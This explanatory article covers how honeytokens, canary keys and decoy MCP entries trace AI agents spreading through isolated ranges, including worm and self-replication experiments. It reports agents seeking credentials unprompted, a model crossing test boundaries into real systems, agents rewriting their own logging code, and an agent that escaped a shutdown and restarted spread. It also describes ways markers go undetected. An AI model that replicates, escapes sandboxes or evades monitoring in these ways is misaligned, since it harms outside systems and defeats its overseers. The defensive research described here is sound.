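# Honeytokens and canary credentials for tracing how AI agents spread through a simulated network

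## What honeytokens are and why researchers put them in a simulated network

A honeytoken is a piece of data with no legitimate use, which a defender plants so that any use of it raises an alert. It can be a password that opens nothing, a medical record for a patient who never existed, or a spreadsheet that no employee has reason to open. Security teams have planted honeytokens in company networks for more than twenty years to detect intruders. Researchers who study AI agents now plant them in simulated networks to trace how an agent, or a group of agents, got from one machine to the next.

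### Agents, credentials and ranges

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps to reach a goal. When asked about a failed backup, a chatbot suggests causes, while an agent opens the log, finds that the disk is full, deletes some old files and runs the backup again. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing agents as systems that write and execute code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications. The number of steps can be large. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attack in which a single agent process created 276 follow-up tasks for itself over 19.5 hours.

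A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an access key for a cloud account, or a token that an application stores to keep its user logged in. Credentials are central to lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine or account to another in the same network. In the attack just mentioned, the agent found a customer's access token in the deleted history of a code repository. The token still worked, so the agent used it to take administrative control of the customer's workspace and obtain short-lived keys to Amazon's cloud, though the keys lacked the permission the attacker wanted. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a case from Microsoft in which an agent searched public code, found a leaked secret, signed in with it and was pulling data out of a protected store five minutes after the search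 began.

Nobody should use a network that people depend on to study how AI agents spread, so researchers build a range, which is a simulated network of machines, accounts and data cut off from real systems. A small range might have a mail server, a file server and a dozen laptops, all virtual, along with invented staff and emails between them. *Inside the Tracebit Deception Factory* (2026) describes an automated range where Tracebit, a company that makes decoys, tests them against AI agents under controlled and repeatable conditions. Ranges are useful largely because a researcher can reset them, change one thing and release the same agent again.

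### Decoy machines and decoy data

Honeytokens are related to an older tool, the honeypot, which is a decoy machine or service. Jiménez Román, Almenares-Mendoza and Sánchez-Macián (2025), in *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot*, sort honeypots by how much an intruder can do with them. The most limited kind is a program that imitates a service just well enough to record connection attempts. The least limited is a complete system, often a virtual machine, that the intruder may take over entirely, so it needs strict isolation to prevent its use as a base for further attacks. A network of connected honeypots is called a honeynet. AI researchers also use "honeypot" in a different sense, for a test scenario that tempts a model to break its rules.

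A honeytoken is decoy data, such as a fake password in a text file, and can sit on an ordinary working server. For tracing, the important difference from a honeypot, such as a fake login page, is that an intruder can copy a honeytoken and use it somewhere else. A honeypot stays where it is, and an alert from it means that someone reached it.

A canary credential is a honeytoken in the form of a password, key or access token. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) gives the standard example of a key that appears to be for an Amazon cloud account but grants no access and alerts its owner if anyone tries to use it. Here, "marker" means any honeytoken or canary credential used to trace movement through a range.

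### Three stages of the idea

Planting false data to catch a thief is much older than computing. Map-makers are said to have added fake towns and roads to catch competitors who copied their maps, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll described in *The Cuckoo's Egg* how he planted files to track a German hacker. The name "honeytokens" dates from February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros used it in a mailing-list discussion of intrusion detection. He asked why decoys had to be machines or networks when accounts and documents would also work. Lance Spitzner, who worked on honeypots, forwarded the message to a second list the same day. In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner (2003) wrote that where an organisation's detectors raise 5,000 alerts a day, a honeypot might raise only 5 or 10, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

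In July 2003, Spitzner explained the idea at length in an essay, Symantec's *Honeytokens*, which defines a honeytoken as "a honeypot that is not a computer". Its best-known example is a hospital database with hundreds of authorised users. Deciding who may read which record is complicated, and rules that try to do so produce many false alarms. So the hospital adds a record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. No such patient exists, so nobody needs the record for treatment, and a member of staff who opens it is probably looking for gossip. The trick was already old, but Spitzner gave it a common definition and explained plainly why it works.

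Systems usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled values from which the original is hard to recover. A thief who steals the file and recovers the passwords anyway can log in as any user without the login looking unusual. To detect such logins, the cryptographers Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed in *Honeywords* (2013) that the file should hold several possible passwords for each account, and they recommended 20. One is genuine and the other 19 are decoys, called honeywords. A separate, hardened machine called the honeychecker stores only the position of the genuine password in each user's list. When someone logs in, the main system finds which entry matches and sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if it differs from the stored position.

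In the ideal case, a thief cannot tell the decoys from the genuine password. A thief who tries one of the *k* = 20 passwords then succeeds with probability 1/*k*, or 5%, and sets off the alarm with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*, or 95%. Juels and Rivest call a method of making honeywords "ε-flat" if no thief can pick the genuine password with probability greater than ε, which is larger when the decoys are easier to spot. They point out that even a 25% chance of an alarm on each account could expose the systematic abuse of a stolen file.

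Two features of the honeyword scheme matter for tracing. First, it stores the list of decoys on a different machine from the password file, so an intruder who steals the file still can't tell which passwords are decoys. Second, barring a very lucky guess, only someone who has read the stolen file can know a honeyword, so a single login attempt with one exposes a theft that happened elsewhere, perhaps months before.

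Canarytokens, which the security company Thinkst presented in 2015, made honeytokens easy to deploy. Thinkst's *Canarytokens.org* describes a free service that generates a web address or hostname containing a unique identifier. Whenever anything requests the address or looks up the hostname, Thinkst's server notifies the owner. Spitzner's planted credit-card numbers had needed a detector to watch the database or network traffic for them, but a Canarytoken could sit in a mailbox or document with no sensor nearby. Thinkst credited earlier work by Spitzner in 2003 and by Spafford and Kim in 1994. The form for creating a token also asks the owner to note where it will go, in case it fires six months later and nobody remembers. These notes serve as a simple planting record, a list of which marker went where and when.

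The range of types has since grown. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* counts dozens, including cloud keys, Word documents and database dumps, with alerts that can show the time, the network address and the software that made the request. According to Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), such decoys work because they match the intruder's aims, so an attacker who wants access to a cloud account cannot resist a cloud key. Some evidence suggests this holds for AI agents. Help Net Security's article on leaked secrets reports a test in which the security company GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the instructions asked for a general security assessment without mentioning credentials.

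### From "someone used it" to "someone has been there"

The use of a honeytoken is informative only because nobody should have a legitimate reason to use it. That assumption can fail for mundane reasons. Zeltser warns that planted web addresses are the noisiest honeytokens, because people click on links and automated build and indexing systems fetch any address they come across. The assumption is easier to secure in a simulated network, where the owner decides which programs run, but a backup job or a simulated employee that opens every link would still break it.

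For tracing, each marker must exist in only one place, so that its use also shows where the user, or the user's source, has been. Spitzner's essay already gives an example, in which a company that suspects someone of reading its executives' mail plants a message in each vice-president's inbox with a different login for a decoy finance server. The login used at the server identifies the mailbox that the intruder has read. A few months earlier, Herzog (2003), in *Honeytokens and detection*, had imagined tracing on a larger scale, with tokens planted in a database so that after a theft "we can watch how it moves around" from one organisation's detectors to the next. He recognised that the organisations would have to share their lists of tokens and cooperate. This isn't an obstacle in a simulated network, where one owner controls every machine and has the whole list.

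Suppose a researcher plants a canary key only in a notes file on the build server, the machine that assembles the company's software. Some hours into the experiment, a laptop in the accounts department presents that key to the simulated cloud service. The planting record shows where the key was stored, and the alert shows where it was used. Something read the file on the build server, and the key reached the laptop. This is evidence for one stretch of a propagation path, the ordered steps by which agents spread from machine to machine. If the researcher had also copied the key to the file server, it could have come from either server. If the researcher had planted a guessable password instead, its use would hardly establish an origin.

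Commercial practice now follows the one-marker, one-place rule. GitGuardian says in Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) that its product ties each decoy to a particular machine and file and includes both in the alert. This kind of record helped the software company Grafana Labs during a breach. Its *Canary tokens* recounts how an attacker copied secrets from the company's repositories and ran a tool to check which ones worked. One of them was a planted Amazon key, and checking it triggered a notification. Because the security team knew where they had put that key, they could identify the attacker's exact entry point from that single notification.

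### Why complete logs are not enough

The owner of a simulated network can record every command, every connection and every file that an agent opens, which companies rarely do on their own networks. This raises the question of what a honeytoken could add.

Researchers put honeytokens in a simulated network partly because of the volume of activity they would otherwise have to search. The agent that attacked Perplexity made about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its peak, and a simulated network may run many agents for days. Even a complete record does not guarantee that anyone will notice what is in it. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, describes how Anthropic, prompted by an OpenAI disclosure, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had crossed the boundary of a test environment and compromised other organisations' real systems.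 The earliest compromise dated from April 2026, and the evidence went unnoticed in Anthropic's own transcripts until that review.

*Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes attacks on Active Directory, the Microsoft directory that holds an organisation's users and machines. Many of these attacks use the directory's normal functions and generate the same events as ordinary work. To spot them, an analyst has to correlate events from several sources and sometimes notice that an expected event is missing. An analyst can detect an attempt to read a decoy entry in the directory without correlating events in this way.

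A more specific reason for using honeytokens is that logs record each connection and file read as a separate event. Suppose an agent reads forty files on the build server in the morning, and a login with an unfamiliar key arrives from the accounts laptop that afternoon. The logs don't show which file the key came from, because the agent could have kept it in its working text for hours, put it in a shared document or passed it to another agent in a message, and a list of connections doesn't record any of that. If the key is a honeytoken, researchers can trace it to the file because the same unique string appears in both the file and the login.

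*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which decoy machines offered canary cloud keys to anyone who asked. Over six days an operator took 53 of the keys and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. In the last episode, the attempt came from a machine that had never contacted any of the decoys. The key it presented linked it to the theft, which connection records alone would not have done.

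If the owner of a range has every transcript, a text search can trace exact copies of any unique string within it, so a working credential would largely do as well as a honeytoken. But working credentials tend to have several copies and several legitimate users, so finding one in a new place may mean little, and a search only helps someone who already knows what to look for. The logs also stop at the edge of the range, while a honeytoken can still raise an alert beyond it. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) uses honeytokens this way, to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes. Researchers therefore have reason to keep both logs and honeytokens, and a range is one of the few places where they can compare honeytoken alerts with complete records and count what the honeytokens missed.

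### What a marker cannot show alone

Honeytokens will miss some activity. A canary credential, for example, raises an alert when someone uses it but not when someone only reads it. In GitGuardian's test, the agent found eight of the nine credentials, but the model then declined to use any of them. If all nine had been canary credentials, the researchers would have received no alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on decoy directory entries describes a similar gap, since an intruder who targets only one or a few accounts is unlikely to touch the decoys.

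An alert also leaves much of the key's path unknown. It shows where the key was used, and the planting record shows where it was placed, but the key may have passed through other machines in between. The agent that used the key may have received it from another agent that had read it. The alert doesn't show when the key was read, which could have been a minute earlier or the day before.

Intent is harder still to establish. Spitzner's essay warned that a honeytoken may catch a confused employee as easily as a malicious one, and that other evidence is needed to tell which. The ambiguity is, if anything, greater with AI agents, since an agent may try a key because it thinks this is part of its task. In Anthropic's Siren evaluation, agents are given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents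 Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models reached or looked outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios but rarely misused what they found, and the rate fell to about 2% or less when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules. A honeytoken alert would look the same whether or not the agent had been told where the boundary was.

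## Deciding what counts as spread and which routes to mark

Before planting any markers, a researcher has to decide which event counts as spread, because the choice can change the result. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the security laboratory Palisade Research in which AI agents had to break into a machine and set up a working AI model on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the machine in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only 2, so its rate of spread is 100% if gaining control counts and about 6% if only a working copy does.

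### Five events to keep apart

Suppose again that a researcher has planted a canary key in a notes file on the build server and nowhere else. An agent may read the file, and it may use the key by presenting it to another machine. It may gain control of that machine, meaning it can run its own commands there, and it may start a copy of itself there. It may also pass what it has learned to a second agent, which then acts on that information. Each of these events can happen without the others, and each leaves different evidence.

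Reading a canary key leaves the least evidence because it raises no alert, so the researcher needs a log of file accesses or, better, the agent's transcript. These records can differ. An agent that searches a thousand files for the word "password" opens all of them, but the model receives only the few lines that the search returns. Some planted documents do raise an alert when opened, depending on the program used.

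Markers are good at detecting use, but a key that opens nothing can reveal only an attempted move, because the other machine refuses it and the agent stays where it was. To follow successful moves as well, the researcher needs scoped credentials, which work only in the range and for a limited time and purpose.

Evidence that an agent controls a machine is on the machine itself, for example an unfamiliar process running under the administrator's account. Researchers have to choose how much control counts as compromise. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) count a machine as compromised only when the agent can run any command as an administrator, though they note that their agent could copy itself with fewer privileges. This threshold excludes machines where an agent works from an ordinary user's account.

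Other researchers infer control from flags, which are short strings that an agent collects from target machines as proof of having reached them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) invalidated a run in which an agent collected 19 of 27 flags, because the agent had looked up published solutions. They could verify only 14. A planted string, whether a flag or a marker, proves that an agent reached a machine only if the agent could not have found the string anywhere else.

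No marker triggers an alert when a copy of an agent starts running. A copy that inherits its parent's notes may later use a planted key from the new machine, but an agent that stayed on its original machine and routed its traffic through the new one would trigger the same alert. The researcher therefore has to look for the running copy itself.

When one agent passes information to another, a marker helps trace it only if the information includes the marker and the second agent uses it. A machine's address or a description of a weakness includes no marker, so the connection is visible only in the text of the message.

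Here, "spread" means that an agent, or a copy of it, gains control of a machine or account that the researcher did not give it at the start. Reading a secret and trying it are steps towards spread. Starting a copy is replication, which needs a separate count because one agent can control ten machines without copying itself to any of them. Passing information to another agent counts as communication unless the recipient gains control of something new as a result, or the message gives the sender control of the recipient, in which case it counts as spread.

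An agent's claim that it has taken over a machine should count as spread only if other evidence confirms it. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) divide lateral movement into chains of nine or ten tasks and give each task a condition that shows whether it succeeded, such as a new process running under the administrator's account. A second language model checks the evidence and decides whether the condition holds. In the runs where agents followed an expert's plan, the researchers checked each verdict against the logs by hand. They also track "premature progression", where an agent moves on before completing the current task.

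### The Toronto worm experiment

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploited. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto described a worm they had built that uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it targets. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, and it fits on a single graphics processor.

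The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers, a printer and a camera. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. Each run began with one agent and lasted seven days. On average, the agents correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4.

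Guan and colleagues summarise this as 73.8% of the network exploited and 61.8% holding a copy. The second figure is 20.4 out of 33. The first matches 23.1 out of 31.3, the share of identified weaknesses that the agents exploited, rather than 23.1 out of 33, which is 70.0%. The difference is small, but it shows why researchers should state the denominator for each percentage.

About one in nine of the machines that the agents controlled never received a copy. In the main runs, a copy was a new agent program without its own language model, because the researchers kept the model on shared processors outside the simulated network so that they could run many experiments at once. Each copy sent its requests for reasoning back through its parents to the starting machine. The researchers also ran a separate test on the five machines meant to have graphics processors, giving the agent administrator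 credentials in advance. In that test, the agent installed the model as well as the agent program in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

The number of generations measures how far the chain of copies extends from the starting machine, which is generation 0. A machine that receives its copy from there is generation 1, and so on. The runs reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. A high number doesn't necessarily mean that many machines were compromised, and the worm could have covered the network in a single generation if the first agent had copied itself directly to all 33 other machines.

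The family tree of copies can also differ from the route that information took. The worm's agents sent every password they found to a shared store, so an agent could log in with a password that another had found elsewhere. For example, a copy on the web server might find a password that a copy on the print server then uses to take over a laptop. The family tree would run from the print server to the laptop, but a marker would point to the web server. Both are correct, because the tree traces the agents and the marker traces the password, so any rules for inferring a path have to distinguish the two.

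An accident showed how much shared information can affect spread. In one run, which Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, they had packaged a file of administrators' passwords with the worm by mistake. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop all the agents but missed one. It still had the passwords and broadcast them again, which started a second wave.

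The researchers had each agent send its plans, commands, results and changes of target to a central database. But the program that sent these events was part of the agent's own code, which agents sometimes rewrote when an attack or a copy failed. So after each run, a separate script logged in to every machine and looked for running agents and traces of agents that had stopped. Another probe, from the computer hosting the virtual machines, checked whether the worm had administrator access. The published results are those on which the agents' logs and the outside checks agree.

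These checks are better evidence of which machines the worm took over than of the order in which it did so. The times come from the agents' logs, and an inspection after seven days is weak evidence of what happened on day two. Markers could have helped if their alerts went to a collector, a service that the agents cannot reach. The researcher would then know when the worm reached some points on its path, from times that no agent could have altered.

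Guan and colleagues withheld the worm's code, the name of the model, its tools and much of the design that guides its reasoning. They plan to publish the test network and are working on a way for vetted researchers to request the rest. They also gave the worm no means of hiding. It reused passwords across machines in a consistent pattern that detectors could look for, but a worm built to hide might avoid that pattern.

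### Palisade's replication tests

In Palisade's tests, Air and colleagues divide the process more finely, recording eight milestones in each run. The first four cover the break-in: finding a web application on the target, obtaining a login, logging in and gaining full control. The other four cover the copy: finding the model's files, transferring them, starting the new model and getting an answer from it. A run counts as a success only if the new model answers.

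Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, which Air and colleagues give as 6% and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives as around 5%. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 runs and Opus 4.6 in 35, so all of the improvement came after the break-in. An experiment that counted only controlled machines would have shown no progress between the two models.

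The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused 4 of 40 runs, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it attempted and 15% of all runs. The 33% figure is more useful for studying what agents can do, and the 15% figure for studying what they are likely to do.

These results do not show Claude copying itself. Companies offer models such as Claude and GPT through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on the company's servers. An agent that runs on such a model cannot access the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Palisade therefore placed the weights of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, on the starting machine, and the agents copied and launched that model instead. The 81% measures how often Opus 4.6 could break in and install the substitute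 model.

Qwen agents did copy their own weights. The large Qwen3.5 model succeeded in 19% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. A Claude agent's descendants, however, may be Qwen agents, which might treat a planted key differently. The record of each copy should therefore include the model it runs.

Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single initial instruction. Most of the other multi-step tests began each hop from a saved copy of a machine where the previous hop had succeeded. The success rates of 9% for the second hop and 6% for the third therefore apply to each hop alone, and the chance of completing the whole chain would be much lower.

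A copy does not always come from the machine that launched it, either. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site. A researcher who looked only for a large transfer between the two machines would have missed those copies.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that two 2025 studies of replication support opposite conclusions. It describes a substantial gap between performing the separate tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. The Toronto and Palisade experiments narrow that gap because their agents performed the break-in and the copying in one run. But both experiments had weak defences, and Palisade told its agents which machine to attack.

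### Spread that touches no marker

Credential reuse is the easiest route to mark. *CSTS* (2026), which proposes a common structure for security records, lists login sequences, patterns of credential reuse and remote sessions among the traditional evidence of lateral movement. Marking a credential also makes it possible to tell where it came from.

An agent that enters a machine through a software flaw may not need a credential, so it may never touch a marker. For example, a faulty web application might run any command an outsider sends it. In the Toronto network, the first way into 22 of the 33 machines required no credential. Of the other 11, three had logins that the researchers supplied, three had a weak, default or built-in credential, and only five required a credential from elsewhere in the network. If the researchers had made every reused password a marker, they would have traced the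 first entry to five machines at most. On three others, a reused password was useful only after entry, for gaining administrator access.

Agents may also find a credential and not need it. In Palisade's second-hop tests, the agent obtained the target's login in 108 of 114 runs and gained full control in 107, but used the login in only 90. In at least 17 runs, it gained full control without logging in because the flaw already let it run commands on the machine. If that login had been a marker, those runs would not have triggered an alert.

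Many attacks combine the two routes. In a 30-machine network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues watched an agent enter ten web servers through a software flaw and then use keys stored on those servers to reach ten employees' machines. With a different marker on each server, they could have traced the second stage back to particular servers. The markers would have exposed the first stage only when the agent used what it had found on the servers.

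Spread through shared files and messages is harder still to trace with credentials. In one scenario that Mamun and colleagues tested, an agent puts a file in a shared folder and a more privileged account runs it. The agent needs no password for that account, so the researchers check whether a new process is running under it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes malicious instructions that spread between AI applications through shared data stores and messaging channels. One application stores or publishes the text, and another later reads and acts on it, perhaps without any unusual login.

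A researcher who wants to cover all four routes needs at least these records:

| Route of spread | Record that would reveal it | What a marker could add |
|---|---|---|
| Reused credential | Logins on the receiving machine, with the credential, source address and time | The place the credential came from, if only one copy existed |
| Software flaw | Network traffic to the faulty program and the processes it starts, with an outside check for control | Nothing at the moment of entry; possibly a later alert, if the agent uses a marker it found inside |
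| Shared file | Every change to the file, the accounts that opened or ran it, and the processes that followed | The file's role as a source, if it contains a marker that the reader then uses |
| Message between agents | The full text, sender, recipient and time, with both agents' transcripts | Evidence that a secret travelled, if the recipient uses it, but not who sent it |

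## Making credentials, keys and documents that report their own use

A marker is an ordinary string or file, so other software has to send the alert. This is either a server that checks the credentials or keys it receives, or a program that opens the file and contacts an address hidden in it. Which of these sends the alert, and where it runs, mostly determines what a researcher learns from the marker and how soon.

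### Cloud keys

A key for Amazon's cloud consists of an identifier, which the client sends openly with every request, and a secret, which the client uses to sign the request but never sends. To make a canary key, a defender creates a user with no permissions in a cloud account and issues a real key for that user. Rapid7 (2016) suggested using a separate account with nothing else in it. Amazon refuses requests made with the key, but its audit log, CloudTrail, records them, and a program that monitors the log raises the alert.

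According to Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022), the log shows the address the request came from, the service and function the caller requested, and some details of the client software. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* warns that Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes. The thief in hrbrmstr's case took only ten seconds to try a stolen key, so an agent could make several more moves before the first alert arrives. Alerts may also arrive out of order, so researchers should sort them by request time rather than arrival time.

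CloudTrail doesn't log every request. For example, Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* notes that reading a stored file leaves no entry unless the account's owner has turned on more detailed logging. Thinkst fills such gaps from a second Amazon report, which shows when each key was last used. But Amazon produces that report at most once every four hours, and it lists the service but not the function or the caller's address. A researcher could learn from it that someone had used the build server's key, but not from which machine.

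The report covers only long-lived keys, which work until someone revokes them. Amazon also issues temporary keys that expire within 36 hours. Tracebit sees an advantage in these because an alert means that someone took the key recently, whereas a key planted two years ago could have leaked at any time since. A researcher can get much the same benefit, and still use the report, by issuing new long-lived keys for every run, since one account can hold 10,000 of them.

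Tracebit recommends giving a canary key's user a policy that explicitly denies everything, because another resource in the account may grant access even to a user with no permissions. It also suggests putting a label in the user's name, which appears in the log. Anyone who holds the key can find that name, so the label should be a code that can be interpreted only with the planting record.

Some markers report before any request reaches Amazon. One is Snare, a tool that Trevor wrote and describes in *There's an AWS feature nobody uses for detection. I fixed that*. Amazon's client software lets a configuration file name a command to run whenever the client needs a key. Snare's command contacts an alert server and then supplies a fake key. In Trevor's illustrative timeline, Snare sends the alert a hundredth of a second after the agent starts its command. Because the alert comes from Snare's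 command, an agent that copies only the fake key and tries it on another machine raises no alert. Snare is therefore better at detecting use on the machine where it is installed than at tracing movement between machines.

### Passwords and SSH keys

SSH is the usual way to log in to another machine's command line. An SSH marker can be a username and password, or a private key, for an account that gives access to nothing. A decoy login service refuses the attempt and records it immediately. Thinkst's *Incident Objects* lists the details that the company's decoys report, which are the time, the username, the client's software version, and either the password or the public half of the key. The client never sends the private half, so the planting record has to include the matching public key to identify which marker was used.

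A password, unlike a cloud key, isn't tied to one service, so an agent that finds one may try it on the file server and the mail server but never on the decoy. Every login service in the range, not only the decoy, should therefore forward its failed logins. Ordinary servers log the username of a failed login but not the password, so each marker needs a username that appears nowhere else.

Unique usernames also help with databases. A client for MySQL, a common database system, sends a scrambled form of the password. Thinkst's decoy tries to recover the original from a list of common passwords, so it would not recover a long random marker. The researcher could scramble every planted password in the same way and compare the results, but using unique usernames is simpler.

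An SSH key can raise an alert even when nobody has chosen to use it. The standard client automatically offers any key stored under a default name to any server it contacts. If a marker key is stored that way, an agent that connects to the decoy for some other reason will present the key without having read it. The alert then shows that the key was on the source machine, which may be where the researcher put it.

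### Configuration files

A configuration file usually contains both a service's address and the credentials for it, so an agent that uses the file unchanged will contact the server that the researcher is watching. Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines, stores both in a file called a kubeconfig. Thinkst's *Kubeconfig Token* describes a version in which the address leads to a server run by Thinkst and the credentials are unique to that file. The server returns permission errors and sends an alert, so the researcher doesn't have to wait for a cloud provider's log. It won't detect an agent that copies the credentials and tries them on a different cluster.

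For a database, *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests a configuration file that gives a unique host name as the database's address. The first step in connecting is to look up that name, which raises the alert. Thinkst's *A Kubeconfig Canarytoken* (2021) mentions another option, a fake copy of a whole database that reports when someone loads it into a database server. People often load such a file because it is awkward to read otherwise, but an agent can search it as text, which raises no alert.

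Many AI agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a configuration file lists the tool servers available. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a fake entry for this file, a newer marker designed specifically for AI agents. Its owner can choose to receive an alert whenever an agent connects to the listed server, or only when it calls one of the server's tools. The alert gives the source address, the type of request and the name of any tool called. In one of Thinkst's examples, an organisation had disabled MCP in its code editor, but the agent read the file and wrote its own web requests to the server.

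Zeltser, in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, warns that the owner's agent will connect to the decoy at the start of every session unless someone tells it not to. In a range, a connection may therefore mean only that an agent started up on that machine. A tool call is much better evidence than a connection, and Zeltser's decoy also records the call's arguments, such as a database query. The decoy can answer the call with a canary cloud key, which triggers a second alert if the agent uses it, perhaps from another machine.

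### Documents and host names

A marked document raises an alert when someone opens it. Black Hills Information Security's *Bugging Microsoft Files* explains how to build one in Word. The defender inserts a picture that Word must fetch from a web address unique to that document, and sets Word not to store a copy, so Word requests the picture every time someone opens the document. The server at that address receives the time, the reader's network address and the name of the program.

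A marked Word document triggers an alert when the program opening it fetches a remote picture, and not every program does. Thinkst's *MS Word Token* describes alerts only for files opened in Microsoft Office on Windows or macOS. An agent on a Linux server will usually extract the text with a short script, which doesn't need to fetch the picture. Marked documents are therefore a weak test of what agents have read, unless the agents use a desktop with Office installed.

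The alert also shows where someone opened the document, which may not be where they found it. Wagh (2024), in *Integrating Advanced Security Features into Canarytokens for Enhanced Security in Kubernetes*, asked five people to take as much data as they could from a machine with markers on it. Three copied the files to their own computers and opened them there. Those alerts showed the participants' own addresses, and only the record of where each marker was planted could connect the alerts to the original machine.

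Host names are the simplest markers and the basis of several others. The researcher invents a name that nothing else uses, and the name server responsible for it reports any lookup. The alert usually gives the address of the local name server that forwarded the query, not that of the machine that made it. The local server may also cache the answer, so a second machine's lookup may never reach the responsible server. In a simulated network, the researcher can avoid both problems by logging lookups at the local name server.

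A DNS lookup can carry a little extra data. Thinkst's *DNS Canarytoken* allows about 125 bytes in front of the marker's own name, enough for a machine's name and the run number, which a script has to add at the moment of use. An example on Thinkst's site watches a server's login log and looks up a marker name whenever someone logs in with an SSH key. The same method can raise an alert for almost any event that a machine logs.

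### Catching the reading as well as the use

Most of these markers send no alert when an agent reads or copies them, so detecting a read requires a separate record. In hrbrmstr's case, each key's alert showed only which address used it, and the decoy machines' logs showed which address had taken it.

Wagh wrote a file-access script that logs each time something reads, changes or moves a chosen file. A second group of five people, who knew that the machine contained markers, copied files to their own computers and worked on them offline so that the markers could not report, but the script still recorded the copying.

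A typical log line gives the date and time, an account and machine name, the word "ACCESS" and the path of a password file. The script records the account it runs under, so the name is the same whoever reads the file. Linux's audit system records the account and process that opened the file, which a researcher needs when several agents share a machine. Wagh notes that an intruder with full control of the machine could stop the script before taking anything. Sending each entry to another machine immediately would at least preserve those logged before the script stopped.

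Files on a shared network folder are easier to watch because the server that holds them logs access. The decoy file server in Thinkst's documentation reports the username, the client machine, the file, where the read started and how many bytes it covered. If the marker is at the end of a long file and the agent read only the first few lines, the log will show that the agent didn't reach the marker.

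None of these logs shows whether the text reached the model. To find out, the researcher needs a check between the agent's tools and the model. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes such a check for business customers, in which a server inspects every prompt and tool result before Claude receives it. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview*, the customer runs that server and doesn't have to install anything on the device where the agent works, so an agent that takes over the device cannot turn the check off there. Anthropic has since combined the hooks with honeytokens to stop agents, but a researcher who only wants to record what the model reads would have the server log any marker it finds and let everything through. With an open-weight model, the researcher can put the same check in front of the server that runs the model.

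The hook inspects only what goes into the model. It doesn't inspect the model's answer, according to the data-security company Teleskope, so finding a marker that one agent passes to another also requires searching messages and commands. An exact search will miss a marker that the agent has encoded. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) compared several ways of detecting credentials that a model was leaking. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an exact text search scored 0.73, and a probe that reads the model's internal activity scored 0.998.

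The probe needs access to the model's internals. Chauhan and Revankar describe their numbers as controlled laboratory results, and they left out credentials that a model passes to a tool, which is how an agent would normally use one. For a range, an easier improvement is to search for the common encoded forms of each marker as well as the marker itself.

### Markers in a sealed range

Many ready-made markers stop working in a network cut off from the internet. If an agent tries a planted cloud key there, the request never reaches Amazon. The agent sees a connection error, and the researcher gets no alert, just as if no agent had touched the key. Trevor acknowledges that Snare has the same weakness. If its command cannot reach the alert server, it still supplies the fake key, but nobody receives an alert.

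Letting a little traffic out of the range would allow the markers to report their use, but it would also weaken the isolation, because an agent could send data out the same way. Thinkst's *How do Canaries communicate with the Canary Console* describes one such route, which is convenient in an office. The company's decoy devices write their alerts into host-name lookups, which ordinary name servers pass across the internet.

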